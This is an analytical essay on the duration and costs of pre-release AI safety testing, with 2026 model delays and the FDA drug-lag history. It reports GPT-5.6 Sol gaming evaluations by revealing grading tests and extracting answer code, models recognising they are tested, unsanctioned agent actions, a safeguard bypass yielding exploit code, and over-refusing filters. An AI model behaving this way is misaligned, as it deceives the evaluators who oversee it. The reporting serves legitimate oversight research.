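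Judging a developer's whole argument for safety takes longer than grading transcripts. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. The first version METR reviewed was dated February 11, and Anthropic supplied a revised one on March 3. METR published its reviews of both on March 12, 29 days after the date of the first version. Anthropic had already released the model, so the review did not delay the release.

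Safeguard tests measure how well refusals and filters stop someone who is trying to get around them. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests), even against the best-defended systems. Such tools can replace some human labour, but timing is a bigger difficulty. Testers can measure dangerous abilities with the filters off, as AISI did in July, but they can't test a safeguard until the developer has built it. If they break it, they have to test the repaired version too. A week or two per round is a plausible estimate, though here too testers have published few dates.

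### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public one on laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience. All of them had ordinary internet access, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions from June 26 to August 22, 2025. They worked without guidance on tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA, which together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

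Four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

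Even after eight weeks, the trial was too small to show clearly whether models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the much lower rates they saw, they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard sample-size formula, an 80% chance would require more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

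The trial also shows why a study like this can fall behind model releases. The researchers gave participants OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. They published their results on February 18, 2026, 180 days after the last session. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. The researchers warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

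The biology trial took eight weeks, long enough to repeat AISI's four days of agent runs fourteen times. More computers would not have shortened the trial, because people needed time to learn and cells needed time to grow. Requiring a new trial before every release would delay nearly every release by months. It makes more sense to run such trials occasionally, to check how well high scores on quick biology tests predict real ability.

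### How much time outside testers get

OpenAI gave METR an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before releasing the model in February 2025. METR called the tests it managed to run "preliminary".

Two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless". When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

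Some of that reduction may have been reasonable, because GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance, and by 2025 testers had ready-made tests to run on each new model. But the tester who complained was using those tests and still thought the time was too short, so better tools probably don't explain the whole cut.

Since then, the type of access evaluators receive has improved more clearly than its duration. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access than usual for GPT-5 in August 2025, which allowed a more meaningful evaluation, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November took two weeks. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working out an answer. METR's report lists what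 OpenAI provided but not the number of days.

Outside testers sometimes finish by launch day. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its report on GPT-5 as published on August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. This shows that outside testing can fit into a commercial schedule, though it doesn't prove that the test was thorough or that OpenAI didn't wait for it.

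Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, could not get meaningful results from Opus 4.6 because the model too often recognised that it was being tested, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis on the forum LessWrong. A few more days with the same tests would probably not have helped.

Less is publicly known about the government institutes' schedules. A former federal official told CyberScoop that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. The official said agencies now feel ready to test the models themselves. In November 2025, AISI published alignment findings that covered a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

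The time a law would add also depends on how much testing developers already do voluntarily. A compulsory 30-day test would add about two days for a developer that already gives outside testers four weeks, but could add 25 days for one that gives them five days just before launch. The developers that currently allow the least testing would therefore face the longest delays, and their models are also the ones that most need further testing.

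### Why better models can take longer to test

In June 2026, METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably because the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would mark its work. On another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but the estimate changed enormously when it tried other rules:

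| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

Seven months earlier, METR's treatment of cheating had made much less difference to its estimate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the estimate from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. The difference grew partly because METR has few very long tasks. When it excluded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it had no data left for several of those tasks, and the fitted curve is poorly constrained without them.

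METR treated none of the three figures as robust, and instead relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. More time with the model would have helped only if METR had spent it repairing the tasks or writing new ones, which can take much longer than running them. AISI reported the same problem in July, having found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

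Models also increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 can often tell an evaluation from real use even when it doesn't say so, according to Mowshowitz. AISI reported in April that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the human operators. If a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested, repeating the same test will be just as misleading. Testers have to make their scenarios more realistic or examine the model's internal workings.

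Longer tasks also add running time. Suppose a tester has 100 tasks, five attempts at each and 50 machines. If each attempt takes two hours, all the runs finish in 20 hours. If each takes 20 hours, they finish in just over eight days. Cutting runs short can hide abilities. AISI found that raising the limit on computing changed both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve. The benefit sometimes shrinks as the limit rises. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly beyond five million tokens per attempt, out of a budget of 32 million.

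Eventually a model gets too good for the available tests. By early 2026 Claude models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research, so the company judged Opus 4.6 mainly by surveying 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A survey is quick but a weak substitute for a test, especially when the respondents work for the developer.

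Some developments can shorten testing. Software now does much of the first reading of transcripts, and AISI has released a tool that stops a test once its result is precise enough. Some releases also need less testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed, and in such cases testers can concentrate on what has changed. Testing time will therefore probably jump when a model becomes too capable for the existing tests and fall again once testers have built new ones, rather than rise steadily with every release.

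### What the competing estimates assume

Proposed fixed limits on reviews include 14, 30 and 90 days, and documented cases have taken from a week to most of a year. Much of this disagreement is about what a test should cover. In its two weeks, METR tested for two dangers, using tests it already had, on a model that OpenAI expected to be a modest improvement. The 90-day period in the draft executive order that Trump declined to sign in May would have allowed for classified evaluations by the National Security Agency and for testers from industries such as finance and healthcare, according to CyberScoop. Ninety days looks excessive for the testing METR did, but much less so for this broader set of evaluations.

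The number of test runs needed also depends on how low a rate of misbehaviour people want to rule out. If a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no misbehaviour therefore needs about 3/p runs to be 95% sure that the true rate is below p. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 30 runs where it could have committed blackmail, leaked information or let someone die, and it did none of these. Treated as a single sample, 30 clean runs rule out a rate above about 10% at the same confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

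If each run lasts an hour and 50 run at once, 3,000 runs take two and a half days. Checking them takes much longer, because a person who spends 20 minutes on each transcript needs 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. An evaluator without good automated screening therefore has to accept less certainty or a longer test.

AISI's July runs show that a small test can miss something serious. Only one of its 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol included unsanctioned actions. At that rate, someone who ran the model ten times would see no such actions about three times in four. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and this figure is approximate.

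Two to four weeks seems realistic for testing a model for a defined list of dangers if it improves only modestly on one the testers already know. That is long enough to rerun tests after a late change, as METR had to, and to check more of the transcripts. When a model is too capable for the existing tests to measure, a fixed review period of any length guarantees little, because testers lack a test that works.

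### From test time to release delay

Suppose a developer hands over a near-final model for testing on day 0, finishes its safeguards on day 20, and has everything else ready for launch on day 30. The durations below are invented but close to the documented ones.

| Work | Days needed | One after another | At the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | 2 | Days 0–2 | Days 0–2 |
| Expert red-teaming | 10 | Days 2–12 | Days 0–10 |
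| Agent tasks and cyber ranges | 14 | Days 12–26 | Days 0–14 |
| Behaviour and alignment | 12 | Days 26–38 | Days 0–12 |
| Safeguards | 7 | Days 38–45 | Days 20–27 |
| Final analysis | 5 | Days 45–50 | Days 27–32 |

If the four kinds of test are run one after another, they end on day 50 and the release is 20 days late. Running them all at the same time finishes them on day 32 and cuts the delay to two days, but it takes more people and computers than a small government office may have.

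When the tests run at the same time, only the safeguard test and the final analysis are on the critical path. The agent tasks take twice as long as the safeguard test but finish 13 days before anyone needs the results, so halving their duration would not shorten the delay. Finishing the safeguards two days sooner would remove the delay, as would cutting two days from the safeguard test or the final analysis.

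A late change can put other tests back on the critical path. If the developer reports a bug on day 20 and the agent tasks have to start again, they finish on day 34, the analysis finishes on day 39, and the release is nine days late. The developer's mistake causes most of that delay, but people would blame a rule that required a valid result.

An uplift study would take far longer than any of these schedules allows. An eight-week trial that began on day 0 would end on day 56, and with the same five days of analysis, the release would be 31 days late. If the researchers took as long to analyse and publish their results as Hong and colleagues did, the release would be more than 200 days late.

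The final table gives typical durations for a tester who already has the questions, tasks and equipment. The durations marked as estimates are rough because testers have published few dates for that work.

| Method | Typical duration | What a shorter test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | A few days (estimate) | Abilities that appear only with better prompts or tools |
| Expert red-teaming | One to three weeks (estimate) | Unusual approaches and dangers that need rare expertise to spot |
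| Long agent tasks | About two weeks for METR in November 2025 | Success on the longest tasks, and cheating that distorts the score |
| Cyber ranges | Days to run and about a week to check, going by AISI's July runs | Rare behaviour, faulty tasks and attacks that need many steps |
| Behaviour and alignment | Days for automated transcript checks, about a month for METR's outside review | Rare misconduct, and good behaviour that depends on the model recognising a test |
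| Safeguards | One to two weeks per round (estimate) | Jailbreaks that take persistence, and flaws in the repairs |
| Uplift studies | Eight weeks in the laboratory and nearly eight months to publication for Hong and colleagues | Slow learning by beginners, and any effect too small for the number of participants |

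## What a delayed release costs developers and users

When testing delays a release, the developer sells less in the meantime and may fall behind competitors. Users wait longer for the new model's improvements, and the developer learns later how the model behaves in real use.

Only some of the benefits missed during a release delay are lost permanently. A chemist who gets a better model in July instead of June still makes most of the same discoveries a month later. But if hackers break into a hospital in June through a flaw the model would have found, releasing it in July doesn't undo the damage.

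### The delays of 2026

The US government and AI developers held back several leading models in 2026. Anthropic was the first to do so, in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners so that companies running critical infrastructure could find and patch flaws in their software, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide, but it gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber-defence programme.

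The Commerce Department's ban on foreign users followed three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and contained no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

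The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which Fortune (2026) describes as one of Anthropic's biggest investors. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because every other model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported the decision alongside the limits on OpenAI's next model.

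That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began a partners-only preview on June 26 with about 20 organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe a stricter arrangement, in which the government had to clear customers first. Everyone else got the model 13 days after the preview began, on July 9, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026).

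OpenAI's later delays were voluntary. On August 7 the company said it had paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, and it began releasing the model on September 3. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

| Model | What happened | Length of the wait | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
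| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners only from April | About two months until Fable 5 came out | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | Off the market from June 12 to July 1 | About 18 days | The Commerce Department, for foreign nationals; Anthropic extended it to everyone in order to comply |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Off from June 12; back for some US organisations on June 26 | 14 days for those organisations, longer for others | The same |
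| GPT-5.6 Sol | Limited preview on June 26, general release on July 9 | 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stricter internal controls in August, rollout from September 3 | Unknown without OpenAI's original launch date | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October release shelved | Open-ended | OpenAI |

Only the Sol case looks much like a testing requirement. Fable 5 was already on sale when the order came, so its suspension was a recall. Even in Sol's case, OpenAI kept testing during the preview, so some of the 13 days might have passed anyway. Voluntary delays are also weak evidence of how much a compulsory one would harm developers and users, since a company usually waits only when it thinks waiting is worth it.

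### How much ground a developer loses

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for nearly as long since. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models held the top spot in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day delay would therefore cut a typical seven-week lead by about 60%, to 19 days, and would eliminate a four-week lead.

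That number, the best one opponents of testing have, overstates what a company loses, because the model that takes the lead often comes from the same developer as the one it replaces. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. If OpenAI had released o1 a month late, o1-mini would have kept the lead for that month. GPT-5.4 Pro also lost the lead to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, after seven weeks.

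Many of the leads are also small. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point, and Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 30-day delay amounts to about 1.2 points, much less than the 11-point width of the confidence interval for Fable 5 alone.

Fable 5 never led the index, scoring 161.0 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, so by this measure the suspension did not reduce Anthropic's time in the lead. Customers also care about price, reliability and how well a model does their own work, so a company can lose business without its position on the index changing.

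The loss depends heavily on who else has to wait. If a developer would have launched g days before its nearest rival, then:

days in front = g + rival's delay − own delay

If the leader is 49 days ahead (g = 49), a 30-day delay for it alone cuts its lead to 19 days. If both developers wait 30 days, the leader keeps its 49-day lead but releases a month later. The follower overtakes only if the leader's delay is longer than its own by more than the original gap. A rule that applies to every leading developer can still cause this, for example if reviewers spend ten weeks on the leader's model and two on the follower's, but it is much less likely to do so than an order aimed at one company.

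The government's actions in June 2026 came close to a natural experiment. Without them, Anthropic's Fable 5 would have been on sale for 17 days before OpenAI's Sol arrived on June 26, assuming OpenAI would otherwise have released Sol to everyone that day. If the government had acted only against Fable 5, Anthropic would have had three of those days. Because the government also asked OpenAI to wait, Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and eight in July before Sol's general release. Anthropic therefore lost six days of its head start instead of 14.

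Anthropic's restraint with Mythos earlier in the year had no such offset, which fits Amodei's view that it used up much of a several-month lead. The company seems to have learned from this. According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, its IPO prospectus treats slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together.

A developer that loses market position because of a delay doesn't regain it, but most of what it loses goes to competitors. If Anthropic's customers move to OpenAI, Anthropic's shareholders lose, OpenAI's shareholders gain, and the United States loses very little. Whether Chinese developers also gain is a separate question.

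### Lost sales, and why Anthropic's growth settles little

A developer whose new model is late still sells the old one. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its other models stayed available, and people who wanted to write software with Claude could go on doing so. The loss is therefore:

lost sales = days of delay × (daily sales with the new model − daily sales without it)

Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was over $47 billion in May, according to press reports. That is about $130 million a day, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. If we assume, purely for illustration, that Fable 5 would have raised sales by 10%, the suspension cost about $230 million in revenue, not the full $2.3 billion. Nobody outside Anthropic can supply the real percentage.

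The developer recovers some of the lost sales if the next model also comes out later, because the delayed model then gets its full time on sale. If the next model keeps to its original date, those sales are not recovered. Some costs, such as computing contracts, continue during a delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the prospectus on a computing deal with SpaceX that will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. A company can use idle machines to train models or serve older ones, so a delay wastes only part of such a bill.

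By the end of July, reports put Anthropic's run rate at over $65 billion. A rising run rate is compatible with a loss of almost any plausible size, because nobody can observe what the figure would have been without the suspension. A loss of $230 million is only 2% of a quarter's sales and would be too small to notice in growth that fast. A much larger loss could also go unnoticed. If the suspension had delayed all of the company's growth by 18 days, the run rate without it would have been about $70 billion, at the pace reported between May and July.

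The quarterly figures are just as hard to interpret. Sales reached $11.6 billion from April to June, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. That leaves $4.7 billion of the half-year's $16.3 billion for the first quarter, so sales grew by almost 150% in the quarter that contained nearly all of the suspension. In the next quarter they grew by 45%, to $16.8 billion. Customers who left in June could account for some of that slowdown, but Mowshowitz blames disappointing models, competition from Astra and a possible seasonal dip. He also mentions Fable's data-retention rules, under which Anthropic had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round its safeguards. Anthropic admitted that this carried "real costs", but they came from the safeguards, and it would have incurred them even without a delay.

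The warning about "material revenue losses" in Anthropic's prospectus concerns the government's actions in February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The company warned that measures similar to the June restrictions could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

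The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* noted that a listing near $1 trillion would be difficult with a key product off the market. In June the forecasting company FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by May 21, 2027, from about 88% to 78%, mainly because Anthropic would have to explain the order to regulators and investors. But Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26 and was reportedly aiming to list in mid-November, so the order probably didn't delay the sale for long.

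### What users and defenders lose

A delayed release makes users wait for whatever the new model does better than the best one already available. The difference is often small. A one-month delay amounts to about 1.2 points on Epoch's index, which someone drafting emails might not notice. The loss is larger for users whose task the new model can do and the old one can't, because they go without that ability for the whole month.

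Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little danger of that kind, and it also took very little from defenders who wanted a model for that job. The main loss was everything else that Fable 5 did better, which had nothing to do with the government's concern.

Defenders have the strongest complaint about delay. OpenAI objected in June that the government's process kept the best tools from "cyber defenders", among others, and the longer a flaw stays open, the longer someone can exploit it. But a delayed public release also helps defenders who have access in the meantime, because they get the model before attackers do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported about 1,500 disclosures of serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record. Glasswing partners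 had been using Mythos Preview since April, while the general public had Fable 5 for only three days in June.

The timing suggests that early access gave defenders a good deal of the benefit without a public release, although it doesn't prove that Mythos found those flaws. Who gets early access also matters a lot. A hospital in Germany runs much the same software as one in Ohio, but when Mythos 5 came back on June 26, only a set of American organisations got access. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including the foreign ones.

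### Slower learning from real use

Some problems appear only when many people use a model. For example, a flaw that affects one user in 100,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing in a limited preview with 5,000 users across all partners, but it will almost certainly appear among a million users.

When a release is late, developers get this knowledge later, but they still get most of it. They lose it only if they have to settle the design of their next model before they learn it. A limited preview also lets them learn some of it during the delay. During Sol's preview, OpenAI wanted to find out whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work, and 20 organisations can tell it that reasonably well.

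Developers can replace part of the rest with computing power. Before the preview, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attempts to break Sol's safeguards. Such testing helps with deliberate attacks, but much less with predicting what ordinary people will do with a model or where it will annoy them.

Relying on a public release to reveal a model's flaws is risky when a flaw is dangerous, because the first person to find it may not report it. A developer that shares the model with only 20 trusted partners learns more slowly, but may do less damage than one that releases it to everyone.

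### Smaller firms and firms near a threshold

Anthropic could afford to wait because it had $112 billion in cash at the end of June, another $19 billion in short-term investments, and older models to sell. A start-up with one product, $60 million in the bank and costs of $5 million a month would spend a twelfth of its money during a 30-day delay, and investors might not replace it.

Few such companies train frontier models, though, and most proposals exempt them. Among small firms, a delay would most likely affect customers that have built products on another company's model. They have no say in the release date, and no government reviewer would hear from them. A predictable delay is much easier for them than a sudden one because they can plan their own launches around it.

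Under the thresholds that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, a developer with modest AI revenue that planned to spend $105 million a year on computing for training could avoid screening by cutting that to just under $100 million. Its customers would get a slightly weaker model on time, and nobody would record the difference as a delay. This affects only the narrow band of firms just above a threshold, since a company spending $1 billion has no such option.

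Uncertainty about government reviews can affect many more developers than the reviews themselves. When the government hasn't published its criteria, a developer has to guess whether its model will need a review and what it must do to pass. The DeepLearning.AI article questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, but argues that if they do, companies need to know the standard in advance.

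### The cost of releasing a model and then withdrawing it

A day without a model does more harm after launch than before it, because before launch nobody depends on the model. By June 12 people had built Fable 5 into their work, and Anthropic gave them no notice because the government had given it none. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the order "nuts" and recorded his access failing while he was using the model.

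Fable 5 also came back worse in some ways. The new filter blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding. Some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions. These problems lasted beyond the 18 days, although Anthropic might have needed the same filter if someone had found the weakness before launch.

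A delay before release can therefore pay for itself if it makes a withdrawal less likely. Let W be the length of a withdrawal in days, k the cost of a day's withdrawal compared with a day's delay, and u the amount by which testing cuts the chance of a withdrawal. The delay is worth having, on commercial grounds alone, if:

days of delay < u × k × W

With W at 18 and k at 3, which is a guess, a withdrawal is as bad as a 54-day delay. Five extra days of testing are worthwhile if they cut the chance of a withdrawal by more than about 9 percentage points. Thirty extra days would have to cut it by about 56 points, and it is hard to believe any test could do that. A commercial developer therefore has good reason to accept a short delay to avoid a withdrawal, but the harm that testing might prevent to other people would have to justify a month's delay.

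Even five days may not achieve much without an agreed standard. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. The government still pulled the model three days after release, over a weakness that Anthropic considered trivial. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, and asked for a transparent legal process for the government to block unsafe models. Such a law could specify which findings justify a withdrawal. Without that, a developer whose model passes every test before launch still can't know whether it will stay on sale.

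## What the FDA drug lag showed, and how far it applies to AI

The United States has never required AI developers to wait for an official test result before release, so opponents of such a requirement take much of their evidence from medicine, where companies need FDA approval to sell a new drug. In the early 1970s, researchers found that British patients were getting many new drugs years before American patients. This drug lag, the extra time a drug takes to reach patients in a country with stricter review, is the best-known evidence that compulsory testing can cause deaths.

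### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

A 1938 law already required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on his complaint that companies were selling new drugs of doubtful value at unusually high prices. Congress would probably not have acted on it without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, nearly all of them in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, but some American doctors had received it for experiments that officials barely supervised. Amid the alarm, Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments in 1962.

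*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) sets out the main changes. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also had to submit their plans for human trials to the FDA, which could change or stop the trials. And the FDA no longer had to decide by a deadline. Previously, a drug could go on sale if the agency had not objected in time.

Thalidomide was a poor argument for most of the new requirements. In their 1975 book *Regulation and Drug Development*, Wardell and Lasagna point out that the requirements would not have prevented a similar tragedy. That is clearly true of the efficacy rule, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative. The new control over trials was more relevant, because the drug had reached Americans through trials.

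### The drugs Britain had first

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared new drugs in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), he reported that nearly four times as many had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. His book with Lasagna gives details for 180 drugs, of which 82 were on sale in both countries by the end of 1971. Of those 82, 14 had appeared in both countries in the same year.

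| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drugs that this country had first | 43 | 25 |
| Average lead on those drugs | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Total lead on those drugs | 120 drug-years | 59 drug-years |
| Drugs on sale only in this country | 77 | 21 |
| Total time on sale for those drugs | 256 drug-years | 68 drug-years |

The 2.8-year figure leaves out the drugs that Americans got before the British or at the same time, though people often quote it as the delay for a typical drug. Across all 82 shared drugs, Britain's net lead was 61 drug-years, or about nine months per drug. The 77 drugs that Americans couldn't buy at all are stronger evidence of a loss.

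Some individual delays were long. The United States was the 56th country to get cromolyn sodium, which helps prevent asthma attacks, five and a half years after Britain approved it. The FDA did not approve propranolol for angina until 1973, and by 1975 it had still not approved it for high blood pressure, though doctors abroad used it for both. In a later essay on the Cato Institute's website, Wardell wrote that the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973.

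Having more drugs available doesn't necessarily make people healthier, so Wardell and Lasagna also tried to estimate lives lost. Their best-known example is nitrazepam, a sleeping pill much less dangerous in an overdose than barbiturates. Britain had it about five years before the FDA approved a comparable pill. American poison centres recorded 1,514 accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills in 1966 and 1969 combined, or about 3,700 over five years at that rate.

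Econlib, an online economics reference, gives those 3,700 deaths as the possible toll of the delay. Wardell and Lasagna judged that about a third of them, roughly 1,200, would have been preventable, because nitrazepam had taken about a third of the market in New Zealand. Even that would have required officials to endorse the new pill and companies to promote it vigorously. But Wardell and Lasagna also thought the poison centres had missed many deaths.

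Because new drugs reached Britain sooner, more patients there suffered side effects from them. But Wardell and Lasagna found only three products that Britain alone had sold and later withdrew or restricted as toxic, and they judged the total harm small compared with that from older drugs. They concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being stricter.

Both countries in this comparison reviewed drugs. A British committee checked safety and left most questions about efficacy to doctors. Companies did not have to cooperate until September 1971, but almost all of them did. The drug lag therefore shows how much delay a strict review adds compared with a light one, and is much weaker evidence of how much delay is added by having any review at all.

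### Peltzman's missing drugs

The economist Peltzman wanted to know how many drugs the 1962 law had prevented, so he counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened under the old law, he assumed that companies introduce new drugs to close a gap between what the market wants and what it has:

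new drugs in a year = k × (drugs companies want on the market − drugs already there)

Peltzman estimated the number of new drugs companies wanted to introduce from prescriptions and spending on doctors. Using data for 1948 to 1962, he found that k was about 0.67, meaning that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Actual introductions fell short by an average of 25 a year, and he attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

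He then used sales and prices to estimate how much more buyers valued new drugs than they paid for them. For the drugs introduced in a typical year, this benefit was $51.9 million annually before the law and $9.9 million afterwards. The $42 million difference would recur every year, so at a 10% discount rate each year's missing drugs represented a loss of $420 million.

Peltzman weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. If advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they learned how well it worked. But demand hardly changed over four years, which suggested that the waste had been trivial. Using harsher ratings from experts at the American Medical Association, he estimated the annual saving at $100 million to $150 million at most, and probably less than half that. He concluded that the law cost consumers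 as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

Peltzman also claimed that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have worked about as well as the FDA's reviews. His own data cast some doubt on this. The association's experts rated 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or poor value, but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The drop from 20% to about 10% just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The FDA may well have been screening out bad drugs, though with the loss of many good ones. The paper leaves the law's effects on drug safety to a separate work.

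### Late drugs and missing drugs

Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year for 15 years, until something better replaced it. If it arrives three years late, 3,000 people die who might have lived, compared with 15,000 if the company never develops it.

Companies had good reason to abandon some drugs after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), cite estimates that the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, but by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did. By 1976, according to another article from the Cato Institute, development took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation had become concentrated in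 large multinational companies, which could better afford the cost.

Companies spent most of the added time and money on the trials, before the FDA received an application. Faster reviews do little to bring a drug to market if no company thought it worth testing.

### What the critics said

Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the mid-1970s, conceded that there was a lag, as Time's *Medicine* reported, but disputed its importance. In 1974 he said that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed fairly steady for 22 years, so Americans were losing only trivial ones. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for this claim. Most academic lists of important drugs also showed a decline, and the newest drugs' share of the market fell from 20% in 1961 to 5.5% in 1971.

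Other critics agreed that drug introductions had declined but blamed other causes. Schmidt argued that drug companies had already made the easier discoveries, which would explain why introductions were also falling in England, France and Germany. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies so badly that new drugs would have become rarer even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". A scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly said companies would have adopted the new, more expensive safety tests anyway, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

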